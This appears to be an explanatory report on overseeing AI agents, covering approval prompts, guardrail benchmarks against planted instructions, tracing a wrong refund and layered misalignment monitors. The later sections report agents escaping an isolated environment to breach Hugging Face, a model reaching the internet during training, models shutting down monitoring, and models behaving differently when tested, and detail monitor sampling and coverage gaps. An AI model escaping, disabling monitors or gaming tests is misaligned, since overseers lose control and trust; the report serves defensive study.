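### Fewer approvals or none

One response to these results is to ask people for approval less often and give them more information when asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts in deployed products show a raw command on a single line, which is about the least informative option. It cites Anthropic's figure that running commands unprompted in a sandbox cut approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Approving a whole plan instead of each step also reduces the number of prompts.

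Selective review can stop more bad actions than universal review. If a share *s* of dangerous actions reaches the reviewer, who catches a share *d* of those, review stops

$$s \times d$$

of all dangerous actions. Reviewing everything at the testers' rate stops 13.6%. A reviewer who catches 60%, as in Yan's study, stops more than that as long as the rules send at least 23% of the dangerous actions to review. The two rates come from very different tasks, so this only illustrates the trade, but it shows that a fairly crude rule, such as holding refunds above €500, could be enough.

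Raising *d* is difficult, and better information doesn't reliably do it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed and tested a new display of a web agent's work, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. With so few people, the study could easily have failed to detect a modest gain in accuracy.

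Changing what people approve may help more than changing the display. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four forms of supervision with 48 participants. Agents that worked from a plan took fewer problematic actions, but participants' success at stopping such actions once they appeared did not improve as much. This suggests that it is better to set a task's limits before it starts than to rely on someone to interrupt it.

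Mitchell and colleagues propose measures for reviewers, such as training them to recognize fatigue, rotating them through the job, and adding deliberate friction at important decisions. Feedback might also help. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues resolved 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their earlier work. Every participant received this feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement.

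The main argument for replacing approvals is that a person added only 0.6 points to the classifier's score. In a long stream of shell commands, that is a small gain for hundreds of interruptions, which drive some users to turn off all checks. If nobody reads the prompts, a company may also wrongly believe that someone has reviewed the action. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still lets through 11% of the dangerous commands. He would prefer to keep harmful tools and data out of the agent's reach.

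The argument for replacing human approval with a classifier seems strong for routine coding commands, at least where the alternative is a developer clicking through prompts, but it is much weaker for refunds. A classifier that receives only the conversation can't take into account that a courier has found a lost parcel, and it has no authority to decide whether the shop should pay a doubtful claim. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Some companies will have to keep human oversight because the EU's AI Act mandates it for high-risk AI systems (Langer, 2026).

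A company that relies on human approval can use Anthropic's method to measure how often its reviewer misses errors. The shop could add invented refund requests with known errors to the officer's queue, with the payment disabled, and count how many the officer refuses. If the officer caught 45 of 60, the estimated catch rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84%. The planted requests should be about as rare as real errors, which makes the test slow. At six reviews a day, with one planted error in every 20, testing 60 would take 200 working days, so a small shop would have to accept a rougher estimate or pool results from several reviewers.

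## Benchmark tests of guardrails on tool calls

Researchers test guardrails by building a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known correct outcomes, and running the same agent on it with and without the guardrail. Companies' own reports usually lack this comparison, but the benchmark's customers are invented and its tools are often simulated.

### What GuardianAgentBench measures

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 580 office tasks in customer service (118), e-mail (117), calendars (105), finance (99), business intelligence (77) and internal company knowledge (64). Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells one of the three agent platforms in the test.

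Each task gives the agent one to seven tools, and most tasks need one to three steps in sequence. In one customer service task, a user asks for every order from the past 30 days. The agent has to look up the customer and today's date, work out the date range and then request the orders.

In 182 tasks, the researchers made a tool's response harder to handle by having the tool return an error, several matches instead of one, a very long answer, an incomplete answer or planted instructions. In one version of the order task, the tool returns three orders but gives the total as five. The agent should report the discrepancy and not invent the other two orders.

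To pass, an agent must make the expected tool calls and give an accurate final answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges both, and agreed with human annotators on 56 of 60 sampled cases. Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the six models, averaging 74.8% on its best platform. The choice of platform changed a model's average by less than four points.

The researchers sorted the wrong tool sequences into five types. These are the shares for agents without guardrails on LlamaIndex, the platform on which the team later tested its guardrails:

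| Model | Missing call | Repeated call | Wrong tool | Wrong or missing arguments | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 22.3% | 15.3% | 15.4% | 1.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 52.1% | 20.5% | 13.7% | 11.5% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 57.2% | 21.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 39.6% | 28.7% | 14.6% | 12.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.4% | 22.2% | 13.1% | 8.2% | 1.1% |
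| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 29.5% | 23.6% | 4.8% | 3.3% |

Naik and colleagues conclude that stronger models tend to leave out calls, while weaker ones pick the wrong tool or repeat themselves. But GPT-OSS-120B, which had one of the lowest scores, left out calls about as often as GPT-5.2 Pro. Both models come from OpenAI, so leaving out calls may depend more on how a company trains its models than on how capable they are.

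### Three checks and two retries

The team then added three guardrails that run before each round of tool calls. One checks the arguments, another looks for required tools the agent has skipped, and the third looks for redundant or irrelevant calls. The paper calls them rule-based, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs all three, with access to the whole conversation. The results are therefore evidence about language-model checks and provide little evidence about fixed rules in code.

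If all three checks pass, the tool runs. If any check fails, the agent receives the reasons and can revise its plan, up to two times. If the second revision also fails, the harness blocks the call permanently, alerts a person and gives them the full history. Naik and colleagues don't report how many runs ended in an alert, how long the checks took or what they cost.

The guardrails lowered the failure rate of every model:

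| Model | Failed without guardrails | Failed with guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.3% | 20.6% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 29.2% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 33.2% | 25.5–30.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.9% | 26.2–31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35.8% | 28.1% |

The last column is the first column minus the reported gains. The ranges for two models use the smallest and largest gains among the six, 2.8 and 7.7 points.

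Safety instructions in the system prompt barely improved the scores of the three strongest models, but they raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 5.5 points. That is most of the gain the guardrails produced for that model, and the instructions cost far less.

With guardrails, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 30 of the 151 tasks it had failed without them, and failed two of the 429 it had passed. Agents don't behave identically every time, so it might have passed some of the 30 on a second attempt anyway. But chance should also have turned a similar number of passes into failures, and only two changed that way, so the improvement looks real.

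Naik and colleagues don't break down the results with guardrails by failure type, so it is unclear which failures the guardrails fixed. Missing calls may be the hardest for this design to catch. The guardrails can detect a skipped eligibility check if the agent still requests a cancellation, but if the agent answers the customer without requesting any tool, they have no call to inspect and presumably never run.

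### Why a reason can help

When a guardrail rejects a tool call and gives a reason, the model can correct its mistake. Suppose a customer writes about order 4417, but the model in a support agent requests a refund on order 4471. If the guardrail denies the request without a reason, the model may send the same request again. If the guardrail returns the message "Order 4471 belongs to a different customer", the model can find the right number in the conversation and submit a corrected call.

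This works because the agent already has the information it needs. A reason would be less useful if the customer had never given an order number, although it might prompt the agent to ask for one.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) compare feedback with plain blocking, which GuardianAgentBench doesn't do. Their guardrail uses fixed rules in code to check each call against the customer database and the history of the run. They tested five small and medium-sized Qwen models on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company, with 278 tasks per model in each condition.

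| | No guardrail | Denial only | Denial with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions later carried out correctly | – | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

When given a reason for a denial, agents repeated fewer forbidden calls and recovered in 9.1% of cases instead of 5.5%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). The two-point gain in completed tasks is less certain (p = 0.13). Even if each of the 14 extra recoveries had turned a failed task into a completed one, they would explain only one of the two points. Most denied actions stayed denied with or without a reason, which is often the right result, since some of them broke rules that no correction could satisfy.

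A program can sometimes use the rules to correct a denied call. In a later replay, a search program found a permitted version of 88 of the 252 calls that the rules had denied because of an argument's value. In 64 of the 88, it redirected a refund to the original payment method. The search took a median of two milliseconds. The agents never received these corrections, so the effect on completed tasks is unknown.

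In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested their company's product on 400 scenarios with four commercial models. Agents made unsafe tool calls in 10.6% of runs without a guardrail, 7.7% when it blocked calls and 7.1% when it also gave feedback. The paper's headline reduction of 33% is for the version with feedback, whose small advantage over blocking alone could easily be due to chance (p = 0.614). Agents revised a plan only 31 times in 1,600 runs, which left little chance of detecting a benefit from feedback.

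None of those 31 revisions led to a different unsafe call. This is weak evidence that feedback doesn't teach an agent how to get around a rule, because with so few revisions the true rate could still be as high as 9%. The text reports that agents completed about 71% of tasks in every condition, while a figure caption gives 34–38%. Neither set suggests that the guardrail reduced completion.

It is also unclear how much the content of the feedback matters. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied guardrails that predict an action's consequences and pass the prediction to the agent. Some of the safety gains persisted when the researchers deliberately corrupted the predictions, so an interruption may make an agent more careful whatever the message contains. To separate the effect of the interruption from that of the content, an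 experiment would need a group of agents that receive an irrelevant reason. GuardianAgentBench, LeanGuard and RAIL Guard all lack such a group.

Giving a reason for a denial still seems the better default when the agent can correct its mistake. It takes little extra work once the check has run, and in these tests it did no measurable harm compared with a denial without a reason.

### A guardrail trained to revise plans

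Feedback should matter more when only part of a task is legitimate. If a customer asks for a delivery date and the order's notes field contains planted instructions, stopping the whole run protects the shop but leaves the customer without an answer.

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail trained for such cases. The paper's framework, TRIAD, checks the agent's plan before each tool call. Its guardrail model, Tri-Guard, lets the call proceed, refuses the task or sends the plan back with an explanation. The agent can revise a plan up to three times. Tri-Guard is a fairly small model, with nine billion parameters, and was trained on explanations written by GPT-5.4.

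The main test combined 51 harmless tasks with 40 attacker instructions. These are the averages for four agent models when the instructions arrived in a tool's result:

| | Attacks that succeeded | Original tasks completed | Agent refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 69.0% | 41.5% | 3.6% |
| TRIAD, same guardrail model before training | 5.4% | 26.5% | 53.2% |
| TRIAD with Tri-Guard | 7.8% | 72.7% | 16.1% |

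When the instructions were in the user's own request, Tri-Guard cut successful attacks from 79.9% to 13.0% and raised completion from 15.4% to 64.5%.

The middle row shows why attack success alone is a poor measure. The untrained model stopped slightly more attacks by making agents abandon many legitimate tasks. The researchers also tested TS-Guard, an existing guardrail model, in the same framework. With Qwen3-32B as the agent model, only 4.2% of attacks through tool results succeeded, but the agent completed just 0.6% of its original tasks.

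The average gain in task completion also comes mainly from agents that were easy to mislead. GPT-5.1 completed 70.4% of tasks without a guardrail and only 72.8% with Tri-Guard, although Tri-Guard cut successful attacks from 27.4% to 11.4%. A company using a model that resists most attacks can expect a smaller benefit.

Tri-Guard raised the average refusal rate on the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, a separate benchmark, from 1.6% to 15.6%. If a shop handled 10,000 requests and ten of them encountered planted instructions, Tri-Guard would, at the rates above, prevent about six successful attacks and cause about 1,400 extra refusals. It might refuse far fewer ordinary shop requests, since agents with Tri-Guard completed nearly as many of the 51 harmless tasks as agents without it when there was no attack. A shop would need to measure refusals on its own traffic before relying on either result.

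The guardrail also added 5.1 seconds to the average step, which had taken 1.9 seconds. The support agent's four-step refund would take about 20 seconds longer.

Fixed rules that are too strict can be just as damaging. In a second test, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change anything. Successful attacks through the user's request fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom tasks, which rarely require changes, completion stayed at about 75%. Read-only access therefore suits an agent that answers questions, but one that issues refunds needs narrower rules.

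### Rules, classifiers and language models

In *LatentRiskBench*, Cong, He and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of guardrail on the same enterprise tasks. In some tasks the violation is visible immediately, while in others it depends on earlier steps. For example, sending a marketing e-mail is normally fine, but not if the agent earlier copied internal prices into the draft.

| Guardrail | Visible violations left | Violations from earlier steps left | Tasks completed |
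|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Keyword filter | 50% | 100% | 98% |
| Rules for each step | 13% | 100% | 98% |
| Rules that also read earlier steps | 17% | 92% | 98% |
| Llama Guard 3, a trained classifier | 67% | 100% | 99% |
| Language model judging the current action | 10% | 67% | 96% |
| GuardAgent, which reasons about the whole run | 8% | 39% | 94% |

The 100% figures are less serious than they look because the researchers designed those cases to make the final action appear harmless. Llama Guard 3 is also a content moderation model, so it was unlikely to recognize a missing approval.

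The language models did best here, but the information a check receives may matter as much as the kind of check. LeanGuard's rules are ordinary code, yet they can verify that the customer owns an order and has confirmed a change, because they read the database and a record of earlier events.

Rule-based guardrails are much faster than guardrails that use models. In robot simulations, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found that rules alone added almost no delay per task, while fine-tuned classifiers added 0.12–0.60 seconds and designs that call a language model several times added 7.6–22.8 seconds. *Jev-Guard* (2026) reports that its own guardrail took an average of 1.3 seconds to review each task, compared with 4.8 seconds for a language-model judge. Agents completed 51 of 64 normal tasks with the faster guardrail and 57 with the judge, a difference that could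 be due to chance.

Language-model checks also use more computing power. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, checking every action against predicted consequences multiplied token use on digital workflows by 6.3. A lighter check by Cong and colleagues cost about $28 per 10,000 actions, with a median delay of 0.43 seconds.

Fixed rules give the same answer every time, so a developer can find and correct a mistake, but the rules miss cases their author didn't foresee. Classifiers and language models can handle unfamiliar wording, but their error rates can change greatly with the workload, as the two tests of Claude Code's auto mode showed. For refunds, it makes sense to start with rules on ownership, price and earlier payments, and to use a language model only for what those rules can't express, such as whether the call matches the customer's request.

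### What the guardrails leave uncovered

A check on tool calls can't stop harm in the agent's reply. In customer service and travel tasks, Sankar and colleagues found that attacks that did harm through the reply still succeeded in 30.2% of runs with their guardrail, compared with 41.0% without it. Even without an attacker, if a support agent promises a refund but never requests one, a guardrail on the refund tool has no call to check.

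None of these tests measures whether a guardrail can detect a customer's false claim about a broken parcel or an error in the company's own records. LeanGuard comes with a mathematical proof that its program applies the written rules correctly, but the proof assumes that the database is accurate and that the rules describe the policy properly. The guardrail will therefore enforce a wrong price if the shop's database contains one.

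### How far the results carry over

Naik and colleagues chose their three guardrails after observing how agents commonly failed, then tested them on the same benchmark. A fairer test would use new tasks. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), for example, a rule written after the failures were known caught all 50 cases in which an agent used the wrong tool, with no false alarms on the study's clean runs. But it flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that had passed. The rule required a particular sequence of tools, and real agents can reach a correct result in other ways.

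GuardianAgentBench may understate false alarms because it excludes tasks with several equally valid routes. Excluding them makes scoring more reliable, but it also makes it easier for a guardrail to recognize a departure from the right sequence. A support agent that can look up either the customer or the order first would probably cause more false alarms. The simulated tools also return prepared answers, so the benchmark doesn't include changes during a run, such as another employee refunding the order.

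Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped create the tasks, ran the guardrails and judged the results. It could therefore have steered agents towards answers it would later approve. Human reviewers checked every task, which limits the risk, but a different judge would have been better.

Teams also tend to get the best results from their own methods. *ToolSafe* (2026), which introduced TS-Guard, reports that its feedback improves both safety and the completion of harmless tasks. When Sun and colleagues compared ToolSafe with TRIAD, ToolSafe suppressed attacks through tool results but lowered task completion for two of the three agent models they tested. Different settings may explain the disagreement, but a comparison by a third party would be more useful than another test by a method's inventors.

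Cong and colleagues came closer to normal use by applying their checker to four weeks of records from a real e-commerce marketing agent. They checked the records afterwards without blocking anything, so the test can't show how the agent would have responded to being blocked. Real attackers can also adapt to a guardrail, so results against a fixed set of attacks are likely to be too optimistic.

Even for honest mistakes, the benefit depends on how often the agent fails. Suppose it fails a share *q* of tasks, and the guardrail rescues a share *r* of those failures but spoils a share *s* of the tasks that would have succeeded. It increases the number of completed tasks only if

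$$q\,r > (1-q)\,s.$$

For Claude Opus 4.5 on GuardianAgentBench, *r* was 19.9% and *s* was 0.5%, so the guardrails help if the agent fails more than about 2.3% of its tasks. It failed 26%, but an agent that handles only simple refunds may fail much less often. The threshold is also imprecise because *s* is based on only two spoiled tasks. The 95% confidence interval for *s* alone allows a threshold anywhere from about 0.3% to 8%. A shop might accept some spoiled tasks anyway, since a wrong refund usually costs more than a delayed one.

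## Tracing and the search for causes of failure

Whether a guardrail is worth using depends on how often and how the agent fails. The agent's replies don't reliably show either, so a developer has to look at the trace.

### A trace of a wrong refund

Each span in a trace contains its own identifier, the trace's identifier, a link to the parent operation that started it, and its start and end times. It usually also contains the operation's input, output and any error. Spans for model calls include the number of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

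Suppose Anna Novak logs in to the shop and writes, "The headphones in order 4417 arrived broken." The agent's run produces this trace:

| Span | Parent | Operation | Start | Length | Recorded content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | none | Agent run | 0.0 s | 3.0 s | Anna's message and the final reply |
| b1 | a1 | Model call | 0.0 s | 0.8 s | 900 tokens in, 25 out; requests a look-up of order 4471 |
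| b2 | a1 | Look-up tool | 0.8 s | 0.1 s | Order 4471: headphones, €95, customer M. Weber |
| b3 | a1 | Model call | 0.9 s | 0.9 s | 1,020 tokens in, 30 out; requests a €95 refund on order 4471 |
| b4 | a1 | Refund tool | 1.8 s | 0.4 s | €95 paid to M. Weber |
| b5 | a1 | Model call | 2.2 s | 0.8 s | 1,080 tokens in, 40 out; "Your refund is on its way" |

No span contains an error message, because both tools carried out the model's calls as written. A search for failed operations would miss this run, and the shop would probably learn of the problem from Anna.

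A developer can work backwards from the payment. The refund tool refunded the order it received, which came from the look-up result. The look-up tool returned the order that the model had requested. In span b1, however, the input contains 4417 and the output contains 4471. The error began there, in the earliest span with a correct input and a wrong output. If b1 had requested 4417 and b2 had still looked up 4471, the fault would be in the shop's own code.

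The parent links are little help here because they only show that the agent run started all five operations. They are more useful when several agents share the work. In an example from Panaversity, a site that teaches the OpenAI Agents SDK, a triage agent looks up the order and a billing agent issues the refund, so the links show which agent to investigate.

The developer has to compare the values in the spans to follow the wrong number from b1 to b4. Wang and colleagues propose recording such connections directly, with separate links for what influenced a step and what justified it. The look-up result in b2 influenced the refund but didn't justify it, because the result named a different customer.

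The best place to fix an error is not always the step where it began. A developer can't guarantee that a model will never swap two digits in an order number, but the look-up tool could reject any order that doesn't belong to the logged-in customer.

### What the OpenAI Agents SDK records

The OpenAI Agents SDK traces every run by default. According to *Tracing*, a page of its documentation, the record covers model calls, tool calls, handoffs between agents, guardrails and any custom events the developer adds. The SDK sends this record to OpenAI, where developers can view it on a dashboard. They can turn tracing off for one run or for the whole application. Tracing is unavailable to organizations that use OpenAI's models under a zero data retention policy.

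The spans include the inputs and outputs of model and tool calls unless the developer sets `trace_include_sensitive_data` to false. For voice agents, the SDK also stores the audio by default, which a separate setting controls.

Leaving out this content makes faults harder to find. Anna's trace would list three model calls, a look-up and a refund, all successful, and would look the same as the trace of a correct refund. The shop could add a custom event that records only two internal customer numbers, one for the person logged in and one for the owner of the refunded order. A mismatch would identify the wrong refund without storing Anna's message, although it wouldn't show that the error began in b1.

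Companies can also send traces to other systems. OpenAI's *Tracing module* describes processors, code that the SDK calls whenever a trace or span starts or ends. A company can write a processor that copies the records to its own database.

Traces are easier to move between products that share a format. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording and transmitting traces, and its conventions for generative AI describe how to record model and agent operations. Grafana Labs' *Observing agentic AI workflows with Grafana Cloud* uses OpenTelemetry to send traces from OpenAI's SDK to Grafana's service with a few lines of code. OpenObserve, which sells a competing service, does the same with OpenInference, a related standard for AI applications.

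Two products can transmit spans in the same way but use different field names. In an OpenInference trace, for example, the model's name may appear under `llm.model_name`. A dashboard that expects a different field name could show the span but leave the model blank. Before relying on a new product's charts, it helps to send it one known run and check every field.

### From a trace to fewer failures

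A trace can prevent harm only if a person or program acts on it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team had noticed models reaching the internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI later acknowledged that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

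To reduce failures using a trace, a team has to find the fault, turn it into a test, change the agent and compare failure rates before and after the change. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the testing step. When the company identifies a way a model fails, it often builds a fixed set of tasks around that failure and runs them on later models to see whether the problem returns.

To investigate the wrong refund, the shop could save the input of span b1 and rerun that model call. But a single correct result would mean little, because the model's output varies. If the model swaps the digits once in 500 attempts, a test of 100 attempts would miss the error 82% of the time. The shop would need about 1,500 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it.

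The new ownership check is much easier to test. A developer can request another customer's order through the look-up tool and confirm that it rejects the request, and the result will be the same every time. This test shows that the check works, but not how many wrong refunds it prevents. If Anna has bought two pairs of headphones, the agent could still refund the wrong one, since she owns both orders.

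That is why the shop also has to compare failure rates, which takes many runs when failures are rare. Running both versions at the same time is more reliable than comparing one week with the next, because teams tend to investigate after an unusually bad week, and the following week would probably look better even if they changed nothing.

Test results may also differ from behaviour in normal use, because a model can sometimes recognize that it is being tested. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. But models that did better on the test also tended to do better in production. Such a test therefore seems more useful for comparing two versions of an agent than for predicting the failure rate of either.

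### How well models find faults

A busy agent produces more traces than people can read, so many companies would like a model to read them. This is a form of trace grading, in which a program or a model scores each run or span. Two benchmarks from 2025 gave discouraging first results.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) examines 148 traces from agents that answered research questions (the GAIA benchmark) or fixed software bugs (SWE-bench). Four people with software engineering and debugging experience labelled the location and type of 841 errors in them. Models then received a whole trace and had to list its errors. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the location and the type right only 11% of the time.

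The other benchmark, Who&When, contains records of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested three automated ways to find the agent and the step responsible for each failure. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. In the shop, a method like this might often identify the refund agent as the source of the error but rarely find the model call that swapped the digits.

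Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, got much better results on TRAIL by evaluating each model call and tool call separately, with some context from neighbouring spans. Their system also checks the whole run for problems, such as repeated searches, that can't be seen in any single span. The table gives the share of reported errors that were correct.

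| Method | GAIA, right span | GAIA, right span and type | SWE-bench, right span | SWE-bench, right span and type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace at once | 54.6% | 18.3% | 23.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace at once | 29.2% | 14.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, Madvil and colleagues' system | 82.3% | 61.6% | 86.0% | 63.8% |

About 29% of spans in TRAIL contain an error, so a judge that picked spans at random would find a faulty one about that often. When given the whole trace, GPT-5.4 did no better than this on GAIA and much worse on SWE-bench. It was considerably better at identifying the types of error in a trace, so part of its difficulty may have been matching an error to the right span identifier in a very long file. Judging spans separately largely removes that problem, because the program already has the identifier of the span it sends to the model.

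These scores don't count the errors that a judge misses. Traces in TRAIL have between five and six errors on average, and a judge that reported only one error in a trace, correctly, would score 100% on that trace. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, a vendor of evaluation software, so independent replication would be useful. The GPT-5.4 baseline may also be weak, because an older model got better results on whole traces, although the new system beats both by a wide margin.

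By default, the system fails a whole run if it finds a fault in any span. This produces many false alarms on long runs. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of good spans, and its errors are independent, the system will fail about a third of flawless 20-span runs. Developers can choose a more lenient rule, such as failing a run only when the share of bad spans exceeds a limit.

Even an unreliable judge can be useful when a fault recurs. Suppose 20 failed runs have the same cause and a judge finds the right step 14.2% of the time, independently in each run. The probability that it finds the right step in at least one run is about 95%. The developer wouldn't know which answer was correct, but wrong answers might be scattered over many steps while correct ones pointed to the same place.

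TRAIL and Who&When treat human labels as the correct answers, so they can't show how many errors people miss. Neither benchmark repairs the agent and counts its later failures, so a high score is evidence that a team could find faults faster, but not that customers would receive fewer wrong refunds. Wang and colleagues' survey of 71 works lists evaluating recovery from failures among the field's open problems.

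### Monitoring a run in progress

A monitor reads the record while the agent is still working, and can therefore stop some harm. If the alert takes time *a*, the response takes time *h*, and the harm is complete after time *t*, the monitor can prevent it only when

$$a + h < t.$$

The wrong refund took about two seconds, too fast for a person to intervene, but a monitor could still prevent the next one. If a fault causes four wrong refunds an hour from six in the evening, the shop will have made 60 by nine the next morning, or one or two if a person stops the agent 18 minutes after the fault appears.

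OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a system that the company expanded after the Hugging Face incident. It works in layers, so that most activity gets only a cheap check:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity |
| 1. Reviewer model | A model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
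| 2. Investigating agent | An agent reads the full history and can run code to examine the evidence |
| 3. Automated investigation | For sensitive work, the system compares the transcript with network logs and other records |

After these layers, a person decides what to do. The probes flag many harmless cases so that they miss fewer bad ones. They may still miss unfamiliar behaviour, so a random 5% of the activity they don't flag also goes to the reviewer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. If the probes never flag a certain kind of misbehaviour, the reviewer has a 90% chance of receiving at least one example after 45 occurrences. The sample can therefore reveal a recurring problem but would rarely stop a single incident. Some of OpenAI's most sensitive activity skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer.

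OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the recorded behaviour of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to intervene.

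The replay shows that the recorded activity contained enough evidence for an early alert. But OpenAI had expanded the system in response to this incident, so the result may not carry over to a new kind of attack. Its monitors for misaligned behaviour were also switched off for the original test, and some of the improvement may come from turning monitoring on. A replay also can't show how quickly people would have reacted to an alert, and OpenAI had failed to act on earlier warnings.

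A live incident in September is better evidence. During a training run, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, with the run still in progress. The monitors gave staff a chance to limit what followed, though they didn't prevent the escape. One detected case can't show how many others the monitors miss, and OpenAI has not published its detection rates.

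Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of OpenAI's post, describes practical limits. Because false alarms are common, only alerts about training the most advanced models can wake someone at night, and alerts about most other activity reach people only during working hours. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations that tested the system before the expansion, found several gaps in its coverage, most of which OpenAI says it has fixed.

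OpenAI also uses a version of the system to monitor how customers use its models with the strongest cybersecurity abilities. This version can pause a conversation and alert a business customer automatically, but it doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's reviewers. The shop would still need its own monitor for wrong refunds, because OpenAI's checks for misbehaviour by the model and has no access to the shop's order database.

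### Snowflake's detector

The data company Snowflake has built a similar monitor for businesses. A small model screens records of agent runs and passes those it flags to a more capable model, which also receives information such as the user's role and what the company has authorized.

Snowflake first tried the detector on about 6,000 sessions by staff whose job was to test systems by attacking them. The first stage found risky activity by every participant, but the detector raised no alerts once it took their authorization into account. This shows that context can remove false alarms, but not that the detector would flag a tester who went beyond the authorized work.

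In a second trial, with about 12,000 runs by ordinary engineers, the detector flagged three people. One flag was correct, because an agent had terminated a process for every user of a shared workspace. The other two were false alarms about normal software development. Three other models also reviewed every run, including those the detector had passed, and people examined the runs on which the models disagreed. This review could have provided an estimate of the detector's miss rate, but Snowflake doesn't give one.

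The company now checks about 18,000 internal runs a day and flags less than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36. If each flagged run takes ten minutes to investigate, that is up to six hours of work a day. The low flag rate makes the system practical to run, but it doesn't show whether the system catches dangerous runs.

### Privacy, storage and missing spans

The details that help a developer find a fault are often ones that a company would prefer not to store. Anna's trace contains her message, M. Weber's name and a payment. *Data Privacy* explains that Sentry's monitoring tools always send data such as tool names, token counts and times, and by default also send prompts, tool arguments and results. *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation*, the notes for a package that exports traces, describes a similar default. A company that stops one tool from sending this content therefore has to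 check the others.

Some companies can't delete everything because they have a legal duty to keep logs. The shop could remove card numbers before export, restrict who can read full traces, and delete the text of conversations sooner than the record of which tools ran.

Long runs can also take up a surprising amount of storage. Each model call receives the conversation so far, so a trace that stores every full input saves the early messages again and again. If each of *n* calls adds *k* tokens to the conversation, the stored inputs come to about

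$$k\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. With 500 new tokens per call, a run of four calls stores 5,000 tokens, but a run of 100 calls stores about 2.5 million, or roughly 10 megabytes of text. Saving only the new part of each input would reduce this to 50,000 tokens.

A shop whose agent issues refunds would do better to keep the trace of every run that moved money and sample only the rest. A 1% random sample of all runs is enough to estimate how long the average run takes, but if a customer complains about a particular refund, there is only a 1% chance that its trace was kept.

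A stored trace can still be incomplete, because it has spans only for the operations that the developer or the toolkit records. If the refund function contacts the payment company twice after a timeout, the trace may show a single successful refund. The SDK also sends spans in batches, so a program that crashes may lose the last ones, which are probably the ones that explain the crash.

An agent with enough access could also interfere with the record. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites reports that OpenAI's models had shut down monitoring systems during earlier tests. Wang and colleagues found that few of the systems they surveyed have a documented way to detect altered traces. Storing traces where the agent can't change them would help.

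The shop can check its refund traces against the payment company's records. If the payment company lists 412 refunds by the agent in a day and the traces contain 409, someone should investigate the three missing from the traces.

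## Sandboxes and policy checks outside the agent

By the time the shop compares its traces with the payment company's records, any wrong refund has already gone out. A payment service that refuses refunds above a set amount can block a wrong refund before it goes out, even if the agent misbehaves and its trace is incomplete.

A company can put a refund limit in the agent's prompt, in the harness, or in separate infrastructure that the agent can't change.

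| Location of the limit | Example | How a larger refund could still go out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Never refund more than $200" | The model ignores the instruction or loses it |
| Harness | A guardrail on the refund function | The call takes a route the guardrail doesn't cover, or someone changes the harness's settings |
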